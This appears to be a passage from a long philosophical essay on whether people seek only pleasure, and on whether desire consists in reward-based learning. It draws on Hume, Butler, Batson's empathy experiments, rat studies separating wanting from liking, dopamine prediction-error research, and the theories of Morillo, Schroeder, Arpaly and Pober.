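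The other claim is that past pleasures shaped our present desires. This is probably true of many desires, since learning from reward is very old and even sea slugs do it. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that if someone cares about others because rewards trained her to, the origin of her concern is somewhat egoistic. They still count her concern as altruism, of a kind they call "non-classical". The origin doesn't matter to the question about hedonism, just as it didn't matter whether the woman had become kind because of her parents' smiles.

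Some behaviour may have no goal. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett suggest that people sometimes help others out of habit, because helping was rewarded in the past, even when they no longer expect a reward. Someone who helps in this way is pursuing neither her own pleasure nor anyone else's good. Batson and Shaw would call such behaviour neither egoistic nor altruistic, because they apply both words only to actions with a goal. A hedonist can also limit her claim to actions with a goal, but then she has to give up the claim that pleasure explains everything people do.

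### Hume's exceptions

Hume often sounds like a hedonist. In Book 1 of the *Treatise* he calls the perception of pain and pleasure "the chief spring and moving principle" of all the mind's actions. In Book 2 he traces most of the passions to pleasure and pain, which he also calls good and evil. On his account, we feel joy when a pleasure is certain and grief when a pain is. When the outcome is uncertain, joy and grief mix to make hope and fear, and as the pain becomes more probable, hope gradually turns into fear and then into grief.

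But in the same section (2.3.9), Hume makes an exception for passions that "arise from a natural impulse or instinct, which is perfectly unaccountable". His examples are the desire to punish our enemies, the desire for our friends to be happy, hunger, lust and a few other bodily appetites. Philosophy Press's summary of Hume adds thirst and the love of life. On this account, these passions produce pleasure and pain rather than arising from them. A hungry man wants bread because he is hungry, not because he has noticed that bread is pleasant, and he enjoys the bread because he wants it.

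The woman's wish for her friend's comfort is on Hume's list, so by this passage he isn't a psychological hedonist. It is less clear how the passage fits with his phrase "all its actions". He may have meant only that pleasure and pain are the most common causes of action, which the word "chief" allows. Some readers think instead that the *Treatise* is fundamentally hedonist and that Hume later changed his mind. He clearly rejects psychological hedonism by the time of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he argues in an appendix against the idea that all concern for others is disguised self-love.

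Hume also argues that when people pursue something because they enjoy the pursuit, they come to care about getting the thing itself. His example is a rich man who hunts because he enjoys the exercise, the difficulty and the suspense. The man doesn't need the meat, and will spend several hours getting half a dozen woodcocks while ignoring ten times the profit elsewhere. Yet he gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because nobody eats them. During the hunt he comes to care about getting the birds, and is upset when he misses.

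The hunter's concern began in pleasure, but he now wants the woodcock itself, so someone could accept that pleasure shapes our desires and still reject hedonism. The example isn't decisive, because Hume says that the usefulness of the game causes no real passion and only helps to hold the hunter's attention. The hunter might well accept an equally exciting afternoon without any birds, but the woman at the bedside would not feel that an equally moving evening with a stranger was as good.

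### Butler on eating stones

Butler's own argument against hedonism, in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), starts from the pleasure people feel when they get what they want. This pleasure seems to depend on their having wanted something already. Without an appetite for food, Butler says, nobody would get more enjoyment "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone". The argument goes like this:

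1. People enjoy getting some of the things they want.
2. They would not enjoy getting these things if they had not wanted them beforehand.
3. So they want some things besides enjoyment.
4. So enjoyment is not the only thing they want for its own sake.

Hume took up the same idea in one of his essays. He says that he feels a pleasure in doing good to his friend because he loves him, but that he does "not love him for the sake of that pleasure".

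Butler has a good answer to a popular argument for hedonism. According to an old newspaper story, Abraham Lincoln once stopped a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud. When a fellow passenger praised him, he replied that it had been "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow to worry about her pigs. Butler would ask why Lincoln would have had no peace of mind. If he hadn't cared about the sow, leaving her there would not have troubled him. His discomfort is evidence that he cared about something other than his own comfort, and his relief afterwards doesn't show that relief was what he wanted.

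But line 2 of the argument is too strong if it is about pleasure in general, because people enjoy many things they never wanted. Someone turns a corner and smells a lime tree in flower, or finds himself in a good mood for no reason. Newborn babies seem to enjoy sugar the first time they taste it. A person who discovers a pleasure like this can go back for more, and his reason may be the pleasure itself.

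The step from line 3 to line 4 is also weak. Hedonists agree that people want things other than pleasure, such as train tickets, but think they want them as means to pleasure. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson make this objection to Butler in *Unto Others* (1998). Suppose a man starts following a football club because he wants something to enjoy at weekends. He won't enjoy the matches until he wants the club to win, so the desire comes before the enjoyment, as Butler said. But it doesn't follow that the desire is intrinsic, since he may drop the club as soon as it bores him. If he still follows it after twenty years of miserable seasons, hedonism looks less likely, but the evidence for that is his behaviour. Butler's argument doesn't show that he must keep following the club.

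Even if some pleasures need no prior desire, pleasure usually directs our attention and motivation towards the things we enjoy thinking about rather than towards itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure. The philosopher Moritz Schlick defended this view in the 1930s. For example, a man looking forward to a concert imagines the music, and the pleasure of imagining it motivates him to go, even if he isn't thinking about how much pleasure he will feel. If this is how anticipation works, pleasure can constantly move people without being their goal. That counts against hedonism as a claim about what people aim at, but supports the view that pleasure helps cause what they do.

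### Batson's experiments on empathy

Introspection can't show whether the woman's goal is her friend's comfort or her own relief, because people are often wrong about their motives. Watching her sit at the bedside doesn't help either, since she gets both at once. Batson and Shaw compare this to having one equation with two unknowns. They propose changing the situation so that a person can reach one goal without the other. In their example, Frank wonders whether his music-loving colleague Suzie is nice to him because she likes him or because she wants him to take her to a concert. When two tickets arrive in her post and she invites John instead, Frank can infer that she was being nice to him because she wanted to go to the concert.

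C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, spent decades applying this method to helping. He uses "empathy" for feelings such as compassion and tenderness in response to another person's distress, and "personal distress" for feelings such as alarm and anxiety. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy produces an intrinsic desire to relieve the other person's need. The obvious hedonist alternative is that people help in order to stop the unpleasant feeling of watching someone suffer. If so, they should be just as happy to leave when leaving is easy.

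Batson and four colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 1981. They told each of 44 female students that she would watch another student, Elaine, work under unpleasant conditions. Elaine was an actress on a videotape, which the students took for a live broadcast. They saw her receive electric shocks at random intervals, which she appeared to find very uncomfortable. After the second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. An assistant then suggested that the observer might be willing to take Elaine's place.

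The experimenters told some students that they could leave if they refused to take the shocks, and told others that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials. They also varied empathy, using a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Earlier research had found that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so her answers closely matched some students' own and were very different from others'. Each group had eleven students, and the shares who agreed to take the shocks were as follows.

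| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

The low-empathy students behaved as the hedonist would predict. Most of them offered to help when they had to keep watching if they didn't, but only two of the eleven offered when they could leave. Most of the high-empathy students offered to help whether they could leave or not (91% and 82%, a difference of one student).

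A study this small is weak evidence by itself, and similarity may affect other things besides empathy. But In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used the same logic and that, when empathy is low, people consistently help less if escape is easy. In other versions, Batson's team changed the kind of need and how they produced empathy or made escape easy, and high-empathy participants still helped when they could have left. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed in a preregistered study of 680 online participants that empathy leads to helping. Egoists can accept that result too, because it doesn't show what the helpers wanted.

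One experiment did not show this pattern. Batson's team told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt a good deal of empathy helped less when they could easily leave. This is consistent with the empathy-altruism hypothesis, because people can want something for its own sake but not enough to endure painful shocks for it. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that altruism is strong.

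The experiments count against the simple hedonist idea that empathic people help in order to escape an unpleasant sight. But a hedonist can propose several other feelings that these people might be trying to get or avoid.

### Other feelings a helper might be after

High-empathy students may have expected to keep feeling bad about Elaine even after leaving the room. If your mother were in terrible trouble, for example, you would expect to feel dreadful even after walking away, and you might help her for that reason alone. If the students expected the same, helping was their only way to feel better, even when they were free to leave. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this suggestion in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could escape *psychologically* from another person's need. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants thought they could easily stop thinking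 about the person.

People might also help because they fear disapproval. In a study by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student, and then got an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some believed nobody would find out if they refused, while others believed both Janet and the experimenter would know. Students who had tried to imagine how Janet felt offered more help than those who had read her notes objectively, even when their choice was secret.

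Even a sealed envelope doesn't rule out a fear of divine punishment, because many people believe that God knows what they do in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a plausible explanation that nobody has systematically tested. To explain why empathy makes a difference, it must also assume that people expect God to be stricter with them when they feel empathy. It also seems to predict that convinced atheists would show a different pattern.

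People can also reward and punish themselves. They may help in order to feel proud, avoid guilt, or share in the happiness of the person they help. The last motive poses a particular problem for Batson, because the helper would be seeking a pleasure she could get only if the other person really was better off. He and his colleagues tested it by telling some participants that they would never learn how the person they helped was doing. Participants seeking shared happiness would then have had less reason to help, but high-empathy participants did not help less.

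Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested that when people feel close to someone, they see that person as part of themselves. If so, helping the other person might be just another way of helping themselves. To measure this closeness, Cialdini's team asked participants to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say to what extent they would use the word "we". But someone who picks two overlapping circles still knows that she and her friend are different people and that only one of them is getting the shocks.

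Even if Batson has ruled out all the egoistic explanations, the people who helped in his experiments may not have been altruists. They may have wanted to do what is fair, or to follow some other rule of their culture, and according to the encyclopedia, defenders of altruism have not even begun to rule this out. This possibility makes no difference to the case against hedonism, since a student who takes Elaine's shocks because she thinks it is right, and for no further reason, isn't doing it for pleasure.

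Batson thinks he has eliminated every known egoistic explanation and is left with altruism. The encyclopedia entry by Stich, Schulz and others calls his work impressive but inconclusive. The entry is right that his work doesn't prove hedonism false, though perhaps no experiment could. For any case of helping, a hedonist can suggest another feeling that the helper might have expected. But each time an experiment removes the supposed goal and people help anyway, the hedonist has to propose another that is harder to test. If she finally says that there is always some feeling that no experiment could separate from the helping, she has no evidence for it, and the altruistic explanation is simpler.

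Studies of small children also provide some evidence. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. Rewarding children for helping seemed to make them less inclined to help later. A child who helped only to get something pleasant for herself should presumably have become keener. Still, these studies control for other explanations much less carefully than Batson's do. For example, the children might already have learned that helping pleases adults.

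### Would evolution favour direct concern?

Natural selection need not have made everyone psychologically selfish. In biology, an animal behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness, roughly the number of its descendants, and raises another's. It doesn't need a mind to do so. Psychological altruism depends on motive. A mother who wants her baby to thrive for its own sake is a psychological altruist, even though feeding the baby increases her own fitness. Protective behaviour doesn't by itself reveal a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism borrows Sober and Wilson's example of a mother bear, who may risk her life for her cubs without acting for their sake.

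Sober and Wilson use parental care to argue against hedonism. They ask which kind of parent natural selection would be more likely to produce. The first kind is a hedonist:

1. She notices that her child is in danger.
2. She feels distress.
3. She believes that helping the child will relieve her distress.
4. She helps.

A parent who cares directly notices the danger and helps because she wants her child to be safe. A hedonist parent helps only to relieve her own distress, so more can go wrong. She may be too drunk or too cheerful to feel the distress, or she may find a quicker way to relieve it than by helping. Sober and Wilson conclude that direct concern would be more reliable, and that a parent with both motives would be more reliable still, because one can work when the other fails. They also argue that direct concern wouldn't be hard to evolve. The hedonist parent must already want her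 child to be safe, as a means to feeling better, so her mind can already form that desire. There is also no reason to think that wanting the child's safety for its own sake would take more energy.

Stich replied in *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* (2007) that this comparison treats the belief in line 3 as an ordinary belief that the parent might lose. It might instead be innate and unaffected by contrary evidence. In the illusion where two equal lines have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, one line still looks longer even after people have measured both. Similarly, a parent might be unable to stop believing, at some level of her mind, that helping her child will make her feel better. She would then help as reliably as a parent with direct concern, so direct concern would have no reliability advantage for natural selection to favor.

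Stich is right that such a parent is possible, so Sober and Wilson can't settle the question by evolutionary theory alone. But his reply mainly defends line 3. A mother who has taken a drug that dulls all distress won't help her child to relieve her own distress, even if she firmly believes that helping relieves it. A hedonist could add that the mother always expects to feel worse later if she doesn't help, and that she can't lose this expectation either. But the more of these fixed expectations the hedonist adds, the less her behaviour differs from that of a mother who simply cares. Schulz later argued that direct concern has another advantage, because a parent who has it needn't work out how helping will affect her before she acts.

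The evolutionary argument is only about what is likely, and it works best for parents and their offspring. It gives some reason to doubt that hedonism accounts for all human motives, but it does much less to explain why a student would take shocks for Elaine.

### Wanting and liking in the brain

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrodes were in certain places, especially the septal area, the rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. Scientists and journalists soon called these places "pleasure centres". The rats seemed to be acting purely for pleasure, which they could now get directly instead of through food or company.

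But researchers had only seen the rats press the lever. Repeated pressing shows that a rat wants the current, in the sense that the current has a strong pull on its behaviour, but not that the current feels good. Kent Berridge and other neuroscientists looked for a separate measure of liking and found one in facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein reported that brain stimulation that made rats eat greedily didn't make them lick their lips more at the taste of food. If anything, the rats reacted as though they liked the food less.

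Berridge and Terry Robinson then studied dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain whose signals often follow reward prediction error. Many researchers had thought it was the source of pleasure. Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that matter most for reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved next to their food without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. They still seemed to like sweetness, though they would no longer go and get it.

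Pleasure can therefore occur without much motivation, and motivation can increase without any more pleasure. This counts against the idea that how much an animal wants something reflects how much pleasure it gets. It also undermines the natural reading of Olds and Milner's experiment as support for hedonism. These findings don't show what people aim at when they deliberate. We can't infer much about that from a rat's facial expressions, which are only indirect evidence even of what the rat feels.

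*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge on rats that had never been short of salt. From time to time, a small stick came out of the cage wall as a sound played, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated the water and soon learned to avoid the stick, and one rat pressed itself against the opposite wall. Then the experimenters injected the rats with chemicals that produce a severe craving for salt. The next time the stick came out, the rats ran over to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

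The rats did this before they had tasted the salt in their new state. All their memories of the stick were unpleasant, so they can't have wanted it because of remembered pleasure. The experiment is strong evidence against the view that animals learn what to want only by finding out what they enjoy. It leaves open whether the rats *expected* to enjoy the salt this time. If they did, a hedonist could say that expected pleasure moved them, but would have to explain where the expectation came from. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* explains the rats' behavior by inborn circuits that make the prospect of salt attractive when the body lacks it.

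Other experiments show that experience of a reward often does affect how much an animal seeks it. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain no longer delivering anything. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although they needed a drink. But rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more. Apparently, the rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn how good it was in that state.

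Balleine also noticed that rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry kept pressing it when full, but mostly didn't open the flap to get the food. A hungry rat might press the lever because it wants to eat, but the full rats' pressing is harder to explain as the pursuit of a pleasant meal, since they seldom collected it.

Terry Robinson and Berridge defended the distinction between wanting and liking in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025). They argue that drugs can make the brain's dopamine systems lastingly oversensitive in some people, who then want the drugs more and more without liking them any more. They also discuss patients with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that act on dopamine and develop compulsions that resemble addiction. Their theory would explain how the addicts on the floor could search for white granules that they knew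 were not cocaine. Something about the granules would trigger the wanting, which would continue even though the addicts knew the granules wouldn't give them any pleasure.

Wanting and pleasure are less clearly separate in people than in rats. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave volunteers a drug that raises dopamine and, on other occasions, one that blocks some of its effects, and then played them music. The volunteers enjoyed the music more after the first drug and less after the second. So dopamine may affect human pleasure in something as complicated as music, even if it makes little difference to how much a rat likes sugar. But this gives little support to hedonists, who claim that pleasure is the goal of everything people want, because wanting and pleasure could share some brain chemistry even if people also want things other than pleasure.

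The addicts are a more serious problem for hedonism than the rats, because they can say what they expect. If a man knows that the granules won't make him feel good and still goes after them, he isn't acting for expected pleasure. A hedonist could reply that he is trying to relieve the discomfort of craving. That may be true of some addicts, but it needs separate evidence. The discomfort would also have to come before the desire for the drug, because if it simply consists in that desire, the hedonist is only repeating that the man wants the drug.

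### If hedonism were true

Even if everybody did pursue only their own pleasure, it wouldn't follow that pleasure is good. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, and that, in the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. But "visible" means that something can be seen, whereas Mill's argument needs "desirable" to mean worth desiring. If people could desire nothing except revenge, that wouldn't make revenge good.

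If psychological hedonism were true, however, it would limit what morality could reasonably require of anyone. If "ought" implies "can", and no one can act except for the sake of her own pleasure, then it makes no sense to tell the woman that she ought to stay for her friend's sake. We could tell her only that she should stay because she would feel better for it, or arrange things so that she would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mill, whom it counts as an egoist, wanted society to shape people's motives so that they would act as utilitarianism requires. This would limit what we could get people to do, but it wouldn't show what was worth doing.

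The evidence against psychological hedonism doesn't refute the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. A reward theorist might even welcome it, because it suggests that people can care directly about reward states that aren't their own.

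## Is wanting something a matter of finding it rewarding?

Even if the woman at the bedside wants nothing for herself, reward may be part of what her wanting is. Carolyn Morillo thought that desires are episodes of pleasure in the brain. Timothy Schroeder, and later Nomy Arpaly, thought that a desire is a fact about how someone's learning system is set up. Both views start from scientific findings about how animals learn from rewards. On either view, we could learn what desires are from brain science, much as we learned what water is from chemistry.

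### How the learning signal works

The simple version of reward prediction error, reward received minus reward expected, works well for a cat that gets more food than usual. It doesn't explain why Pavlov's dog salivates when it hears the bell, before any sausage arrives. To explain that, the error has to reflect new information about future rewards.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents can learn to act well by trial and error, has a formula that does this. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, explains the idea with a weather forecast. Suppose that on Monday you put the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday you put it at 60%. You don't have to wait until Saturday to improve Monday's forecast, because you can lower it towards Tuesday's straight away. Temporal-difference learning treats forecasts of reward in the same way:

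error = reward + discount × value of the next state − value of the present state

Reward here is a number assigned to what the agent has just received. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it behaves as usual, with later rewards counting for less. The discount, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Neither "reward" nor "value" in this sense implies that anything is good. Haas points out that grinding coffee beans can have a high value even though only drinking the coffee is rewarding.

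After each error, the agent adds a fraction of that error to its value estimate for the state it was in.

Suppose a monkey is waiting, a light comes on, and then the monkey gets juice worth 1. Let the discount be 0.9, and let the monkey add half of each error to the old value. Nothing follows the juice, so the state after it has a value of 0. The light comes on after long and unpredictable waits, so the monkey can predict very little from waiting, and we can treat the value of waiting as 0 too.

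At first the light means nothing to the monkey, so its value is 0. The juice produces an error of 1, which raises the light's value to 0.5. On the next trial, the light produces an error of 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) and the juice produces an error of only 0.5. After many trials, the light's value is very close to 1.

| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
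| After learning | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

Learning moves the error from the juice to the light. If the experimenter keeps withholding the juice, the negative errors gradually return the light's value to 0.

### What dopamine neurons do

Wolfram Schultz spent decades using microelectrodes to record from single neurons in monkeys' brains. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes an experiment that Schultz and his colleagues published in 1992. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials they pressed both levers rather erratically, and their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the neurons fired at the light and not at the juice. Other recordings showed that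 when expected juice didn't come, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time it was due. These results match the table's predictions, and in 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used temporal-difference learning to explain them.

Pober notes that in the early trials the neurons fired when the monkeys received the juice, although the real reward was presumably drinking it. He suggests that the monkeys had tasted juice before the experiment, so the sight of it was already a cue, as the yellow skin of a banana is for anyone who has eaten one.

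Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine gives rewards "incentive salience", which makes them attractive enough to pursue, and that it isn't responsible for the pleasure of rewards or for learning about them. Berridge (2012), in *From prediction error to incentive salience*, adds that most computational models cover only learning, although motivation controls behaviour more directly. The rats that suddenly craved salt illustrate this. According to the formula, the stick that signalled salty water should have kept its low value until the rats tasted salt in their new state, but they ran to it at once.

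Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe Berridge's solution as follows. The brain stores how good a thing was, and hunger or thirst raises or lowers that value when the animal meets the thing again. This explains why food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one. It doesn't quite explain the salt case, since strengthening or weakening a strong dislike wouldn't turn it into an attraction.

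Schultz thinks the idea of incentive salience conflicts with what researchers now know about dopamine and learning. He says it dates from before they had separated the first part of the dopamine neurons' response, which has to do with attention, from the later part. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the standard view on different grounds, arguing that dopamine helps animals work backwards from a reward to its cause, rather than forwards from a cue to the reward it predicts. Pober takes these challenges seriously, but he thinks they don't undermine the idea that brains somehow predict rewards and learn from their errors. It is riskier to claim that desires are states of the *dopamine* system.

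### Morillo's reward events

Morillo published her theory in the 1990 article "The Reward Event and Motivation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument has a conceptual part and an empirical part.

The conceptual part of Morillo's argument is that desires explain actions. If wanting tea were only a tendency to get tea, saying that Nora went to the kettle because she wanted tea would explain very little. A desire must therefore be distinct from both the action and the tendency to perform it. The empirical part is that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and that these releases, together with beliefs, start actions. Since episodes of pleasure explain actions in the way we expect desires to, Morillo concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure.

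This makes hedonism an empirical hypothesis, and a chapter of Morillo's later book is called "Psychological Hedonism as an Empirical Theory". She accepted the risk that neuroscientists would prove her wrong, unlike a hedonist who answers every experiment by suggesting another hidden feeling.

They seem to have done so, at least about dopamine. The main evidence for Morillo's view was that the reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and that stimulating it with drugs or electrodes can cause pleasure. But we would expect the same if the system were just one of the causes of pleasure. The encyclopedia notes that some pleasant drugs work without the reward system, and that there are plausible candidates for pleasure itself further along the causal chain. And rats with almost no dopamine still lick their lips at sugar. Morillo could reply that pleasure is some other event in the brain,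 but she would need evidence that this event starts actions. The same rats are evidence against that, because they seemed to enjoy sugar but wouldn't go and get it.

Her theory also doesn't make pleasure the aim of everything we do. A pleasure can motivate people without being their goal, as when a man sets off for a concert because he enjoys imagining the music.

Morillo's *Contingent Creatures* (1995) offers a theory of value as well as of motivation. It treats pleasure, in its publisher's words, as a "distinct, separable, noncognitive quality of experience". Morillo holds that all positive motivation depends on pleasure. She also thinks that, for humans and many other creatures, no nonmoral good except pleasure is good in itself. A nonmoral good makes a life worth living for the one who lives it. Morillo thus defends something like the first two steps of the argument from reward, but her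 claim about the nonmoral good doesn't give anyone a reason to care about another creature's pleasure.

Her naturalistic theory of value looks attractive as long as the event that moves us is also the event that feels good. But if these are different events, we have to ask which one is good. If it is the event that starts our actions, an addict's craving gives him a great deal of value. If it is the feeling, he may be getting very little, which is much more plausible. But then the value of pleasure doesn't come from its power to move us, and the naturalist has to ground it in the feeling itself.

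### Desire as part of a learning system

Schroeder agrees with Morillo that one structure in the brain, the dopamine system, lies behind action, pleasure and some of what we attend to. But he thinks that its activity is a form of unconscious learning, and that pleasure is only one of its effects. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which Pober quotes, he and Arpaly say that to desire something intrinsically is to "constitute" it "as a reward". They mean that the person's reward system treats representations of the thing, such as seeing it or thinking that it has happened, as rewards and uses them to produce learning signals. They explain aversion the same way, but with a punishment system.

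Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner steps towards him, he steps back to match her, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he will take that step more readily next time, and on their theory the smile, or whatever it means to him, is something he wanted. He probably wants his partner's approval for its own sake and wants the smile because it is a case of approval. They call the desire for the smile a realizer desire. In the same way, the woman wants her friend not to be alone, and wants to sit with her tonight because that is one way for her friend not to be alone. The train ticket is only a means to sitting with her.

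A burst of dopamine lasts a fraction of a second, but people can have a desire for years, even while asleep. So Schroeder identifies a desire with the standing arrangement that lets the right thought trigger a burst, rather than with the burst itself. Pober compares this arrangement to the connection between a switch and a lamp, which exists even when the lamp is off.

One advantage of this theory is that it allows for desires people can do nothing about. The woman may wish she had never quarrelled with her friend twenty years ago. It is hard to say what she is disposed to do about that, but the thought of it could still affect her reward system. The theory also allows a desire to stay equally strong while its effects vary. After three nights without sleep, she may barely manage to fetch her friend a glass of water, and may feel little when she does, but it would be odd to conclude that she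 now cares less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this in favour of learning-based theories, because they treat action and feeling as effects of desire, and the same desire can have different effects when a person is tired.

### The man who turns on radios

In 1993 Warren Quinn raised a famous problem for the popular view that desires are dispositions to act. He imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds. The man doesn't do it to hear music or the news, gets no pleasure from it, and can't give any reason for it. He is disposed to turn on radios, but it seems wrong to say that he wants them to be on.

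On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the man has something more like a tic than a desire, because his reward system doesn't treat a radio coming on as a reward.

Pober mentions a harder version of the case, in which the only difference is that the man's reward system does produce the right kind of signal when a radio comes on. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that this man wants radios to be on for its own sake. That may be acceptable, since he would learn from his successes and might get better at finding radios in unfamiliar houses. His desire would be peculiar, but many people's desires are. Whether it would give him any *reason* to turn on radios is a separate question.

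The theory also allows for the woman's unselfish desire. Suppose a neighbour rings to say he has been sitting with her friend all afternoon. The woman gets nothing out of this, but the thought that her friend wasn't alone produces a positive learning signal because she hadn't expected the news. She wants her friend not to be alone, which is what the thought is about. The signal helps to make this a desire rather than an idle thought, but she doesn't want the signal itself.

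She will probably also feel a little better after the call. Schroeder thinks that when someone's brain comes to expect more reward, she usually feels a little more pleasure, even if what she cares about is doing her duty. So on this theory, we should expect someone who cares about her friend to feel the relief that hedonists point to.

### Is the reward system only a cause?

Schroeder objected to Morillo that the dopamine system might cause pleasure without being pleasure. Someone could raise a similar objection to Schroeder's own view. Perhaps the reward system causes our desires, and the desires themselves are the resulting tendencies to act and feel.

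The claim that desire is a kind of learning mechanism does sound strange. The encyclopedia gives the example of a creature that, if Schroeder is right, could desire sunny days without enjoying sunshine, minding clouds, or being inclined to do anything about the weather. Nobody learns the word "desire" by hearing about learning signals, and most of us would say that this creature doesn't care about the weather.

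Schroeder could answer that people also learn the word "water" without learning about hydrogen. Pober calls the method behind this answer natural kindism. We begin with what we associate with desire, mainly that it moves us to act, and then look for whatever in the brain is responsible. If one thing is responsible, that thing is desire, and it may have properties we didn't expect.

This works only if "desire" refers to one thing. "Jade" turned out to refer to two different minerals. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that "emotion" is like "jade", because fear and other basic emotions depend on very different mechanisms from the more complicated ones. If Berridge is right that learning and motivation are separate parts of reward, "desire" may be like "jade" too. If we have to choose between the two parts, motivation is the better candidate for desire.

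Pober thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder found the right system but picked the wrong state of it. He imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it horribly sweet. Since the bar is unrewarding to him, Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that he never really wanted it. Pober admits that they could say this, and that they could add that Homer wanted a certain taste and falsely believed the bar would provide it. But the natural description is that Homer very much wanted the bar and was disappointed.

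Pober therefore proposes that to desire something is for one's reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding. This expectation needn't be a belief, and Homer's watering mouth is a sign of it. His main argument is that desires make us try to get things we don't yet have, so whatever makes us try must be active before the reward arrives. In the monkeys, the activity that came before the reward was the response to the light.

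Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this idea. They say that expectations can be true or false, whereas desires can't. Pober replies that there is no good reason why a desire shouldn't represent the world, especially since their own theory makes representations part of desire.

This disagreement affects what we say about addicts. Arpaly and Schroeder think that drugs make the reward system expect too much, without changing what the addict intrinsically desires. On their view, his drug-taking therefore doesn't express his real desires, and he is less responsible for it. Pober thinks the inflated expectation is itself a desire. His theory fits the addicts who know that the granules aren't cocaine quite well, because their reward systems could still expect a reward that the addicts themselves don't believe is coming. But a desire of this kind can be a mistake about what will be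 rewarding, which makes it harder to claim that getting what we desire is always good for us.

### Desires without a reward system

Imagine an alien who can reason and remember, but whose aims are all fixed at birth. Success never makes her more likely to repeat what she did. She carefully plans a long journey to sit with a dying friend, and grieves when she arrives late. She seems to want to be with her friend, but Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that she has no desires, because nothing drives reward-based learning in her.

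Defenders of the reward theory could limit it to human beings and similar animals, just as a theory of how eyes work needn't apply to every possible creature that sees. They could also define the reward system by what it does rather than what it is made of, so that an octopus or a machine could have one. But the alien has nothing that does this job. Anyone who insists that the alien has no desires, only something that looks just like them, will have trouble explaining why the difference matters.

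Galen Strawson holds the rival view that desire requires feeling. He thinks there could be creatures that are unable to act but are disposed to feel pleased or displeased about how things turn out, and that they would have desires. Morillo and Schroeder can reply that they are interested in what actually produces human behaviour, and that imaginary creatures are no guide to it. That is a fair answer if they only want to explain behaviour. But if desires are supposed to matter morally, it would be surprising if the alien's desires didn't count just because of how she learned, or failed to learn, to care.

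### Where rewards come from

None of this explains why some things are rewards. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and the formula takes these numbers as given. A researcher who trains a driving system decides how many points it gets for arriving quickly and how many it loses for breaking the law. No one does this for a wild animal, which gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out how much they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

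Evolution could explain where the reward function comes from, since animals that found sugar rewarding and burns punishing left more offspring. Juechems and Summerfield accept this explanation for basic needs such as food and rest, but they point out that the same hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian.

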